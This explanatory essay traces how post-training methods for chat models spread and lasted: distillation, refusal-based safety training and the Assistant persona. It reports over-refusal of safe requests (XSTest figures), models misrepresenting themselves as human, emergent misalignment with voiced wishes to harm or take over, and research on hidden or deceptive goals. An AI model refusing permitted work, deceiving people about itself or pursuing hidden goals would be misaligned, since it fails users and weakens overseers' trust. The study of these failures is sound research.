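On Chatbot Arena, the best-known scoreboard, visitors see two anonymous answers and pick one, and the site ranks the models by their wins. Now called Arena, it reached about $100 million in annualized revenue within eight months of starting to sell such tests to companies, according to Lambert. This kind of scoreboard defines a good answer as one that wins a side-by-side comparison. Preference training optimizes for the same thing, which gave it an advantage over any rival method whose benefits do not show up in a single exchange.

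Zephyr's team trained with TRL, Hugging Face's own library of training code. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026) reports 3 million downloads a month for TRL, against 101,600 for veRL and 3,600 for OpenRLHF, two libraries aimed more at large training runs. The real gap is probably smaller, since download counts include automated reinstalls and veRL has slightly more stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. Other popular tools, including Unsloth and Axolotl, run on top of TRL, so when its maintainers change a default setting, the change passes straight to those tools' users. This looks like increasing returns for the library but not for RLHF, because TRL offers more than 75 training methods and a developer who already uses it can switch between them fairly easily.

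The most complete open recipe came from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory. *Tülu 3* (2024) released data, code and instructions for three stages: supervised training, DPO, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether the model's answer is right. A month later, Ai2 applied the same three stages to another of its models, OLMo 2.

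### Habits that travel with the outputs

Alpaca and Zephyr were made by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The new model can pick up habits along with the skill its developer wanted. An early version of Zephyr prefaced its answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when the question was how to clean a car. These phrases came from GPT-3.5's dialogues, and Tunstall and colleagues filtered them out.

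In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) tested whether a trait that is harder to see, and so harder to filter out, also carries over. They made two versions of the open model Qwen3-32B, one more willing to accept harm to people and one less. On a test in which an AI manager must choose between its business goal and a stated risk to human welfare, the more willing version avoided harm 25 percent of the time and the less willing version 56 percent. Both versions then answered the same science and reasoning questions, and the researchers kept only the correct answers. None of the questions asked for anything harmful, and none of the answers was a refusal.

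Smaller models trained on these answers moved toward their teacher's attitude to harm. A student from the Qwen family avoided harm 59 percent of the time after learning from the cautious teacher and 31 percent after learning from the harm-accepting one. Part of this effect came from the roughly 2 percent of word positions where the two teachers would have chosen different next words, often ordinary ones such as "how" or "rather". When the researchers left those positions out of training, the gap shrank by 29 percent for the Qwen student and by 59 percent for one from IBM's Granite family. Later preference training made the students more cautious, but the one taught by the harm-accepting teacher was still less cautious than one taught by the unmodified model.

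Tang and Yen built their teachers to differ, so the experiment shows that such transfer is possible but doesn't measure how often it happens in industry. The effect was weaker with teachers based on a Mistral model, and it did not consistently change how often students complied with harmful requests. Evidence about released models is rougher. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) compared models' answers and their claims about which company made them. It found high degrees of distillation in most models, with Claude, Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao among the exceptions. Some of its prompts involved role-play, which can make a model misidentify itself even without distillation.

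Distillation, in which one model is trained on another's outputs, can make a behavior last longer than the method that produced it. A developer that never trains on preferences may still end up with a model that hedges like InstructGPT, because the model it learned from hedged that way.

### The dispute over Chinese models

In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their advisory lists the models each company allegedly targeted and calls distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Anthropic had already accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot in February of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts,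 according to Caixin Global (2026), which also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI pushed hard for the investigation. Both compete with the accused companies. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the advisory as an attack on China's AI development.

There is little doubt that Chinese developers distill American models. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found the practice in mainstream industrial use (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 bilingual training examples for an Alibaba model. They warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on more advanced providers.

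It is less clear how much of Chinese models' progress distillation explains. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason those models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The second view fits the published record better, since Chinese laboratories introduced several of the training methods that others now copy, though a company that develops its own methods can also distill.

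American developers also borrow from Chinese models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an investor's essay, cites a report that Alibaba's Qwen models accounted for 1 percent of new adaptations of open models in January 2024 and 69 percent by February 2026. Most of the supervised data for Ai2's OLMo 3 came from Qwen and DeepSeek models. A behavior could therefore pass from an American model to a Chinese one and back without anyone choosing it.

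### Five recipes in four years

Training methods have changed much faster than one would expect of a locked-in technology. Lambert and Finbarr Timbers, who worked together on post-training at Ai2, compiled the main published recipes in June 2026. These are the ones that best show the change:

| Date | Model | Order of training |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | InstructGPT (OpenAI) | Supervised training, reward model, PPO |
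| July 2024 | Llama 3 (Meta) | Six rounds of picking the best answers with a reward model, supervised training on them, and DPO |
| November 2024 | Tülu 3 (Ai2) | Supervised training, DPO, RLVR |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | Brief supervised training, reasoning RL, supervised training on the best results, final RL |
| January 2026 | MiMo Flash v2 (Xiaomi) | Supervised training, about six specialist models, distillation into one |

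By 2024, reinforcement learning (RL) was no longer central to the open recipes. Llama 3's developers used the reward model only to filter answers, and RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) was the last of Tülu 3's three training stages.

DeepSeek-R1 was trained mainly with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's algorithm, GRPO, has the model attempt the same problem several times and compares each attempt's score with the group's average. Suppose two of eight attempts are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25, so the right answers are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. GRPO scales these differences by how widely the scores vary, then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are right, or all wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem. DeepSeek first ran this on a base model with no supervised training and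 used the resulting model to produce examples of reasoning. It then trained R1 itself in the four stages shown above.

At larger scale, training on mathematics, programming and tool use in a single run eventually improved one skill at the expense of another. Multi-teacher on-policy distillation, which began with MiMo Flash v2, splits the work. Separate teams can train a specialist model for each subject. A general student model then writes its own answers, and the relevant specialist scores them word by word. If the student gave a word a 50 percent chance and the specialist gave it 10 percent, the penalty is ln(0.5 ÷ 0.1), or about 1.6, and training makes the word less likely. If the specialist gave the word a higher chance than the student did, the penalty is negative and works as a reward. DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra each used more than ten specialists. Kimi K2.5 and Microsoft's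 MAI-Thinking-1 did not use the technique, but the package page for Hugging Face's *TRL* now lists on-policy distillation as a stable feature.

In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, the conversation that accompanies the survey, Lambert says the field has dropped almost all the standard parts of InstructGPT, at least in published work. Developers use few human demonstrations and no longer train mainly against reward models built from preferences. Even DPO, which had replaced part of RLHF, has largely disappeared from the leading recipes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish much less about their training, so the survey cannot show what they do. But among developers that do publish, these changes are strong evidence that no single method was hard to abandon.

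Frequent changes of method are weak evidence that developers chose each new method on merit, because developers who all copy whichever laboratory is ahead will also change methods often. Nvidia kept a traditional RLHF stage in Nemotron 3 Super and reported large gains from it, which led Timbers to suspect that fashion drove some of the changes more than careful testing did. He also noted that the Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 papers give opposite advice about whether randomness in the model's answers should rise or fall during training.

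Ai2 is a partial exception to the rapid change. When it added reasoning to OLMo 3 in late 2025, it kept Tülu 3's three stages instead of rebuilding around DeepSeek's recipe. Lambert thinks this was easier but left less room for improvement. He attributes the choice largely to Ai2 being too small to run a more complicated process. He also doubts that DeepSeek's approach would have helped much with models as small as OLMo, so Ai2 may have lost little.

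### What stayed, and what outsiders cannot copy

Supervised training is one of two parts of the 2022 recipe that have lasted. Most developers still begin with it, although models now write much of the text. One practical reason is that when Tunstall and colleagues skipped this step and went straight to DPO, the model performed terribly. The step is not essential, though. DeepSeek's first experiment omitted it, and Microsoft trained its specialist models with RL before its main supervised stage.

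Developers also still use preference data, mostly for qualities such as tone and safety, because a program can check a sum but not whether a reply is kind or a warning is needed. Those that dropped DPO generally moved preferences into the rewards for a later RL stage. One of MiMo Flash v2's specialists is a safety model. Lambert thinks developers probably still use some human comparisons, with AI-written ones playing a much bigger role.

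Human preference data, the lasting part of the method, is also the hardest part for an outsider to copy. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developer collected it. Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets come closest. A small contract with a data company costs around $500,000, and the standard terms often forbid releasing the data. Comparisons also work best when the answers come from the model in training or a closely related one, so even a good public dataset loses some of its value when another developer uses it. Many new teams use AI ratings instead.

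Developers publish the instructions annotators use to choose between answers even less often. OpenAI published its InstructGPT instructions in 2022 and later deleted them, though Lambert recovered a copy. Zephyr learned from ratings and dialogues produced by OpenAI's models. A team can therefore reproduce Zephyr's code exactly without knowing what OpenAI told annotators to reward when it trained those models.

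## Refusal as the standard meaning of harmlessness

The crowdworkers who supplied Anthropic's harmlessness judgments worked from very short instructions and were mostly left to decide for themselves what counted as helpful or harmful. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes two separate tasks. For helpfulness, a worker asked the model for help with any text task and chose the better of two answers at each turn. For harmlessness, the worker tried to get the model to do something bad, such as being abusive or helping to plan a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful answer.

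### How a flat no became the winning answer

The two sets of judgments conflicted. A reward model trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance on the other, as expected, because the most helpful answer to a question about robbing a bank is also the most harmful. Training on a mixture of both largely solved this for the reward model, and larger models were less sensitive to the exact proportions.

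The problem recurred during reinforcement learning. Many of Anthropic's early models gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues thought this happened because a reply like "I can't answer that" probably scores very well on harmful prompts, and the model only has to recognize which prompts are harmful to give it. Being helpful is much harder to learn. Training therefore pushed harmlessness to the top of its range while helpfulness lagged.

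They would have preferred a model that acted as a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request was harmful and perhaps trying to talk the person out of it. But their data could hardly teach this. Workers chose the worse answer at each turn and the conversation continued from it, so beyond the first turn the data contained no sophisticated replies to harmful requests. Anthropic partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in training, and planned to have workers choose the best reply in future.

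Anthropic released its harmlessness comparisons, and Meta used them to train Llama 2's safety reward model. During reinforcement learning, Meta used the safety score instead of the helpfulness score on prompts it had marked as risky, so refusals of those prompts were not penalized for being unhelpful.

Most safety tests rewarded refusal. HEx-PHI, for example, consists of 330 harmful instructions, and a model's score is the share of its answers that GPT-4 judges harmful, so a model that refuses every instruction gets zero, the best possible score.

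### Refusing safe requests

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests whether models refuse safe questions. It has 250 safe questions that look dangerous, 25 for each of ten types. One type uses words that also have a harmful meaning, and another places violence in a video game or a sport. A model that answers everything would get a perfect score on these, so the test also includes 200 questions that a model should refuse, most of them made by changing a few words of a safe one. Two people marked each response as a full answer, a full refusal or a mixture.

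These results are for the safe questions. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer puts before the conversation.

| Model | Full refusals | Partial refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70B), original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% |
| Llama 2 (70B), no system prompt | 14% | 15.6% |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% |

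With its original system prompt, Llama 2 treated a question about where to buy a can of coke as a request for illegal drugs. It also fully refused 24 of the 25 questions about violence in safe settings. Röttger and colleagues attributed this to oversensitivity to particular words. Their explanation fits the account Bai and colleagues had given a year earlier, in which the model's main task was to sort requests into harmful and harmless, since sorting by vocabulary is an easy way to do that.

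Mistral 7B without a system prompt refused almost none of the safe questions, but it complied with more of the unsafe ones than any other model tested. GPT-4 refused all but one of the unsafe questions and answered nearly all the safe ones. Most of its false refusals concerned private details of fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number. So a developer could do much better than Meta had at both refusing unsafe questions and answering safe ones.

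The percentages do not measure how often these models refused ordinary users, since the researchers wrote the questions to provoke mistaken refusals. But Meta stopped recommending the system prompt in response to an early version of the XSTest results and similar complaints.

### Safety in the first few words

XSTest exposed a shortcut in how models read requests, and *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found another in how they write answers. A token is a word or part of a word. On HEx-PHI, the smallest Llama 2 chat model began 96.1 percent of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and a small chat model in Google's Gemma family began 96.7 percent with "I am unable".

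To measure the effect of those openings, the researchers tested versions of both models that had been pretrained but had no safety training. Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of the instructions. When the researchers started its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let it continue, the figure fell to 2.1 percent. For Gemma it fell from 85.4 percent to 1.0 percent. Both models had learned from ordinary text that people who begin by apologizing and declining seldom go on to give instructions.

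Safety training can therefore get most of its measured effect by changing a handful of tokens, and it seems to do so. Qi and colleagues compared each chat model with its pretrained version, token by token, along the same harmful answers, using KL divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The gap was large at the first few tokens and much smaller afterward.

Neither stage of training discourages a model from relying on its opening words to refuse. In supervised training, people write examples that refuse from the start, because it would be odd to begin a harmful answer and then decline halfway through. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own answers. Once it reliably opens with an apology, it almost never produces the later part of a harmful answer, so it is almost never penalized for one. The model therefore learns little caution that applies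 when an answer begins in some other way. Qi and colleagues trained a model on examples that start badly and then turn back to a refusal, which often made it meaningfully more robust.

The finding is based on small models from 2023 and 2024. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still says safety training in current models is known to be shallow, but it cites Qi and colleagues for this, so it is better evidence of what researchers believe than of how the latest models behave.

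### Reasoning over a written policy

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a method meant to give models more than a reflex. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes teaching a model the text of the company's safety policies and training it to reason about them before it answers. The company used it for its o-series reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before their final reply. The training has two stages:

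1. Supervised training. OpenAI gives a reasoning model a prompt together with the policy for that kind of request, and tells it to consult the policy. It records the reasoning and the answer. A second model, acting as judge with the policy in front of it, throws out the unsafe examples. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompt and trains the model to produce the same reasoning and answer without it.
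2. Reinforcement learning. As BlueDot Impact explains, a judge model scores new answers against the written policy, taking the place of human raters.

Removing the policy forces the model to learn its contents. It also saves computation, since the model no longer has to read pages of rules with every request. *LLMs之o3*, a Chinese translation of OpenAI's paper, reports the main result, which is that o1 improved on GPT-4o and other leading models in the trade-off between refusing malicious requests and answering the safe questions in XSTest.

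This addressed the crude sorting of requests by vocabulary, but the model still had to either comply or refuse, and for many requests neither is a good choice.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

OpenAI's next method, safe-completions, went into GPT-5 in August 2025. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, kept the first stage of deliberative alignment but gave the model three options instead of two. It can answer fully, give general guidance that leaves out the dangerous detail, or decline with a reason and an alternative. In the second stage, they replaced the reward for refusing correctly with

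reward = helpfulness × safety,

where both scores run from 0 to 1. Safety is 1 for an answer that follows the policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and something in between for a borderline case. An answer can earn a high helpfulness score by doing what the user asked or by offering useful alternatives and a clear explanation.

Their example is a request for the exact electrical values needed to set off a fireworks compound from a distance, and the chance of a misfire. The user might be planning a licensed display or building a weapon. OpenAI's o3, a model trained to refuse, treated one wording as a technical calculation and supplied the values and a list of parts. When a second wording sounded slightly more ominous, o3 reasoned that the policy disallowed it and gave a one-line refusal. Both wordings requested the same information, so o3's response depended on the user's apparent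 intent, and it got one of the two cases wrong.

GPT-5 received the more innocent wording and declined to give the values, on the grounds that they would amount to highly actionable instructions. It pointed the user to the safety standards for professional displays, the manufacturer's data and licensed technicians, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers or a circuit template without numbers.

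Some made-up scores show why training favors that reply:

| Answer to the fireworks request | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the values | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| One-line refusal | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| No values, but standards and a checklist | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Mostly general, with one detail too many | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.63 |

A refusal-trained model gets full marks for the second answer if the training data labels the request harmful, and for the first if the label is harmless. Both answers score badly under the new reward. The last row shows a weakness of multiplying the scores, since a small violation can raise the reward if it makes the answer helpful enough to outweigh the penalty. How often this happens depends on how harshly the judge marks borderline answers.

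GPT-5 still refused, and it concluded in its written reasoning that it had to refuse politely. Under XSTest, an answer that only offers alternatives would count as a full refusal. The reason for refusing and the help that came with it had changed. OpenAI's revised policy on wrongdoing is based on whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to harm, but the user's intent still matters. The model should decline even general information if someone says outright that they want to blow up a building.

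### What safe-completions gained

OpenAI tested the method more carefully than most developers test a change in safety training. It trained two models meant to differ only in this respect and gave both about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. An AI grader rated the safe-completion model safer on requests with unclear intent and about as safe elsewhere. The grader also rated it more helpful, by over a point on a four-point scale when the request was malicious. Part of that last gain comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal 1 and a refusal with safety advice 2.

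Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared the two models on 2,000 prompts. They rated 90 percent of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87 percent of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons, less helpful in 30 percent, and equally helpful in the rest.

The released models showed a larger difference, though o3 and GPT-5 differ in many ways besides safety training. GPT-5's reasoning version was 9 percentage points safer than o3 on requests with unclear intent and 10 points safer on malicious ones. In OpenAI's test of 620 prompts related to biological weapons, 14.7 percent of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's.

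In the controlled comparison, however, the safe-completion model did slightly worse on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were mostly minor, which would fit a model that had learned to accept small violations in return for helpfulness. All of this evidence comes from OpenAI and concerns its own method, but the controlled design and human reviewers make it fairly strong. It shows that a better alternative to the older default was available by 2025.

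### Filters outside the model

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and add separate classifiers, which are smaller models that sort text into categories. An input classifier checks the request and can block it before the main model answers. An output classifier checks the answer and can block it before it reaches the user. The developer can update either classifier without retraining the main model.

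In 2022, Bai and colleagues tried an early input filter that flagged requests unlike ordinary ones. It caught most strange and harmful requests after seeing few or no harmful examples. Output classifiers have since become useful in training as well. For example, Llama Guard, Meta's open family of safety classifiers, can score a model's answers.

Filters bring back the problem of refusing safe requests, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose 100 of a million requests are harmful, and a filter catches 95 percent of them while wrongly flagging 0.5 percent of the others. It blocks 95 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones, so roughly 98 percent of the requests it blocks are harmless. An output classifier can do better on requests with unclear intent, because it checks the answer for dangerous content.

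### From rules to judgment

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave, has moved in a similar direction. On October 29, 2026, the company reorganized it around five values. The foundation is being faithful to what people intend, and the others are minimizing harm, being honest and open, supporting people's own choices, and acting with care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly cover. The document combines firm safety boundaries with attention to the foreseeable consequences of what a model does, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), so a model has to consider more than how a request sounds.

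Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI policy closely, finds the new version philosophically and practically similar to the old one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). The absolute prohibitions and the basic order of priority among instructions are unchanged. In Mowshowitz's reading, the five values are still rules of action, while Anthropic's constitution for Claude emphasizes character.

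On refusals, Mowshowitz seems closer to the truth. An earlier OpenAI update had made the main distinction, ruling out detailed bomb-making instructions while holding that no idea is inherently off limits for discussion. The larger practical change came with GPT-5, when OpenAI began basing refusals on what an answer would enable instead of whether the prompt sought advice on wrongdoing. The 2026 reorganization extends that approach to the rest of the model's behavior, but OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

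### How far other developers have followed

Anthropic was moving in the same direction before GPT-5. According to Yuan and colleagues, Anthropic's February 2025 documentation for Claude 3.7 Sonnet describes preferring whichever policy-compliant answer is more helpful. Microsoft published its own rulebook in September 2026, though this does not show how it trains its models.

There is less evidence about open-weight models, which anyone can download. *Decoding Alignment* surveyed six model families, including Llama, Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. All the developers defined their aims as some version of helpful, harmless and truthful, but they rarely specified which aim should take priority when they conflict, so outsiders cannot tell whether a developer wants a refusal or a careful partial answer. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes training models to refuse as the most common approach to safety, and reports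 growing research on offering explanations and safer alternatives.

Academics have tried deliberative alignment on open models, with mixed results. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) had seven reasoning models act as teachers, writing policy-based examples, and trained six smaller Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on them as students. The students learned to reason about safety but kept some unsafe behavior, which the researchers traced to the original models. A student that gave an unsafe answer often gave a safe one when asked the same thing again. Larger teachers did not reliably produce safer students, and a very small teacher cut the largest student's general ability by about half. Because the examples paired the reasoning with refusals, they still mostly taught the students when to decline.

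### Why refusal lasted

Refusal has persisted in large part because it is easier to implement than the alternatives. A model can learn to refuse quickly, and the experiment with pretrained models shows that a few words are enough. Almost anyone can write a refusal, but writing a good partial answer about biology requires knowing which details are dangerous. Safe-completions also need a detailed policy for each kind of request and a judge that can apply it. OpenAI has both, but a small developer may find it easier to download a set of refusals.

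Refusal is also easy to measure. Nearly all of GPT-4's full refusals in XSTest were worded "Sorry, but I can't assist with that", which a simple program could count. Safe-completions require separate grades for safety and helpfulness, and people can reasonably disagree about both. A developer that reports only the share of harmful requests its model declined would see little benefit from switching to safe-completions.

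These advantages are weaker than the lock-in that protected Stephenson's railway gauge, since OpenAI changed its method without waiting for anyone else. Inertia explains only part of the delay between 2022 and 2025. Yuan and colleagues think a strict boundary was appropriate for early models that could not reason, and deliberative alignment depends on models that can. But the hostage negotiator approach required only different comparisons, and Anthropic had already described in 2022 how to collect them. Meta still used the older set, although it had plenty of comparisons of its own.

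It is harder to show that developers kept refusal because it was easy to defend in public. A harmful answer draws worse publicity than an unnecessary refusal, but enough people complained about Llama 2's unnecessary refusals that Meta changed its advice. Mistral faced the opposite complaint when Röttger and colleagues shared its model's unsafe answers. The company added a note that the model was intentionally unmoderated and soon offered a system prompt that made it refuse more. The prompt was only a few lines long and required no new training, and it raised full refusals of safe questions from 0.8 to 9.6 percent.

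## The chat assistant persona

Mistral made its model refuse more often by placing a few lines of instructions before each conversation. In 2021, Anthropic had used a much longer text in the same way to give a model a whole character. Researchers now call that character the Assistant persona, and most chat products have a version of it.

### Fourteen invented conversations

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, started with a pretrained model that could only continue text. Before each user's question, they inserted about 4,600 words containing 14 fictional conversations between a person and an AI assistant that was always polite, helpful and accurate. A text predictor tends to continue in the style of the preceding text, so the model answered the new question as that assistant plausibly would. Two of the researchers had written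 the conversations ad hoc, before the team had tests to measure their effect.

The team wanted its assistant to be *helpful*, *honest* and *harmless*. A helpful assistant attempts the task, asks for missing details and redirects ill-informed requests. An honest one gives accurate information, is right about 80 percent of the time when it claims 80 percent confidence, and does not misrepresent its own abilities. A harmless one avoids giving offense and politely refuses to help with dangerous acts. The team chose these words partly because they are memorable, and acknowledged that they are ambiguous and sometimes conflict.

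None of the 14 conversations showed the assistant refusing anything. The model often avoided harmful behavior anyway, so it had filled in a trait that was missing from the conversations.

A long prompt takes up space and computation on every request, so Askell and colleagues also used a method called context distillation to build the prompt's effect into the model. They ran the original model with the prompt over a large body of ordinary text, then trained a copy to make the same predictions without the prompt. This differs from training on the conversations in the prompt. A model with the numbers 1 to 63 in its prompt will expect 64 next, but a model trained on that list will not expect a new text to open with 64. Contractors preferred the prompted model to the distilled one only about 53 percent of the time, and the larger models wrote slightly better Python code with the prompt than without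 it. The character therefore took few resources to create and did little to reduce large models' abilities.

AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on OpenAI's GPT-2, let players write their own scenarios from December 2019. One player who wrote a scenario in summer 2020 recalls that one of the most popular was a conversation with a friendly, very helpful advanced AI. The player was recalling this years later, but it suggests that people with no safety program in mind were already arriving at much the same character.

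### From a prompt to an industry

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI evaluated InstructGPT with a framework similar to Askell's "helpful, honest, and harmless". ChatGPT then introduced the assistant character to the public. Other companies followed, and Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* describes the typical result as a single friendly, mild-mannered assistant. *Walkthrough of Anthropomorphic Features in AI Assistant Tools* (2025) used interviews and role-play to elicit a wide variety of human-like roles from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. This method shows that the products can take on such roles, but not how often they do.

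The evidence that companies chose the assistant persona on merit is weaker than the equivalent evidence for RLHF. Askell and colleagues had people compare models, but every model was a version of the assistant. They left out the unprompted model because it would rarely have kept to the dialogue. Their results therefore help a developer build a better assistant, but don't show that an assistant is better than some other way of using a language model. ChatGPT's popularity is evidence that the public liked the persona combined with a free chat window and a stronger model.

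Companies did vary how the character presented itself. The Decoder reported that Claude 3's system prompt from Anthropic asked it to answer as a highly informed individual would, and suggested that this contributed to its tendency to talk as if it were conscious. OpenAI instead steered ChatGPT to stress that it was only a text generator.

### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), by three Anthropic researchers, tries to explain what a developer does to a model when it creates such a character. To continue a story about two rivals for a job, a model needs some representation of what each rival wants, and to continue a forum thread, it needs one of each participant. In the paper's account, pretraining therefore teaches a model to imitate a huge range of people, fictional characters and machines. Post-training then picks out one of them,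 the Assistant, and refines its traits. Anthropic's version for general readers compares talking about the Assistant's psychology to talking about Hamlet's. The paper credits its general idea to earlier writers.

Their best evidence comes from training that has surprisingly broad effects. Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests, and it began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world. This effect, called emergent misalignment, makes sense if each training example is evidence about the kind of character who would give that answer.

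Suppose a model starts with a 1 percent probability that the Assistant is malicious, and that a malicious character is 50 times as likely as a decent one to slip a security hole into someone's program. By Bayes' rule, one such example raises the probability to about 34 percent, and a second to about 96 percent. Now suppose the user asks for insecure code, perhaps for a class on security. A decent character would write it too, so the probability stays at 1 percent. Researchers have tried this change, which they call inoculation prompting. When they kept the same insecure code in the training data but had the user request it, the model did not become broadly misaligned. Real training does not follow Bayes' rule so neatly, and Marks and colleagues consider the strict version of this view somewhat too strong.

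Studies of models' internal activity also support the account. Wang and colleagues found a pattern in GPT-4o that strongly controls emergent misalignment and also appears when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters. Lu and colleagues found an "assistant axis", a direction in a model's internal activity with the Assistant at one extreme, close to helpful, professional human types. The same axis exists before post-training. Marks and colleagues caution that patterns inherited from pretraining may be easier for researchers to interpret than other patterns, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

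Assistants also sometimes describe themselves as human, though developers have little apparent reason to train them to. OpenAI's o3 has claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. Marks and colleagues also describe a Claude model that, while running a vending machine, promised to deliver a customer's order in person and said it was wearing a blazer and tie. Askell and colleagues had warned in 2021 that a prompted model might imitate a person who seems honest while implying, for instance, that it could book a flight.

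Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. The possibilities range from a model that only simulates, with any goals belonging to the Assistant, to a model that has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant to serve them. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a cat poem without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as part of a programmer's notebook file. This counts against the second view, because a model with hidden goals might be expected to show them there, but Claude behaved like a pretrained text predictor.

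Another test counts against the purest version of the first view. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete a user's message in which a coin flip would decide between a probability puzzle and a program for poisoning a city's water. The model wrote that the coin landed on the puzzle 88 percent of the time and on the poisoning 1 percent. Its pretrained version usually gave the two sides about even odds in such tests. The Assistant's preferences had apparently spread to text the Assistant was not supposed to be writing. Marks and colleagues also expect that much more post-training could produce goals that belong to no character, though they did not notice their account becoming less useful during 2025.

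### A character with most of its details missing

If a model builds the Assistant from characters it has read about, it matters which characters were available. In 2021 the training text contained plenty of fictional robots but almost no real conversations with a helpful AI. In 2025, *the void*, by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, argued that this left the new character badly underspecified. Three adjectives and some sample conversations describe how the assistant treats its users, but give little sense of what it cares about or why it behaves as it does.

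One reader compared the model's task to co-writing dialogue for an invented alien. The writer may have notes on the alien's home planet and its usual phrases, but none on its taste in video games or its reasons for talking to humans, so the writer invents these details and builds on them.

On this view, the missing details come from what people write about chatbots. Users post transcripts, jokes and complaints, journalists report on strange behavior, and researchers publish tests. In pretraining, later models learn what an AI assistant is like from this material. It includes safety researchers' warnings that AI systems will deceive people or turn on them, and nostalgebraist worries that these warnings could help cause the behavior they describe.

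There is good evidence that such an effect is possible. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant named Pangolin responds in German. They gave it no examples of Pangolin doing so, but when they told it to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German. Fiction can have a similar influence. Marks and colleagues began a reply for Claude Opus 4 with a line about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued with the goal of making paperclips. That goal is a stock example from stories of AI takeover, and Claude's post-training very likely never rewarded it.

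Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, agreed with most of the essay but thought post-training would outweigh this influence. His toy model has one good character and one bad one, and more discussion of misaligned AI shifts the odds toward the bad one by a couple of bits. Two bits quadruple the odds, so a bad character that starts with a 1 in 1,000 chance ends up with about 4 in 1,000. If the good character is a million times as likely to give the answers that post-training rewards, that fourfold increase hardly matters.

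Another reader pointed out that many characters, including deceptive ones, could give the same good answers during training. Post-training doesn't separate them, so the odds stay at 4 in 1,000. Both arguments hold under their own assumptions. Hubinger is probably right about everyday manners, which training covers thoroughly. The second argument is stronger for situations that training rarely covers, including some that safety researchers worry about most.

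The size of the effect in released products is still unclear. A later essay by nostalgebraist, *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)*, reports a subjective impression that the character has become less coherent as models have grown more capable. This impression, if accurate, would be some evidence against the idea that each generation inherits a firmer picture of the Assistant.

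### How the character can harden without anyone choosing it

Chatbot text on the web can spread an assistant's character without any developer deciding to copy it. In Arthur's model, by contrast, adopters choose an option, and a developer that distills another model usually does so on purpose. One company releases an assistant, its users post its output online, and other companies collect that output along with the rest of the web. Models trained on this data start out more likely to write an AI assistant's replies in a similar style, and some of the text they produce also goes online.

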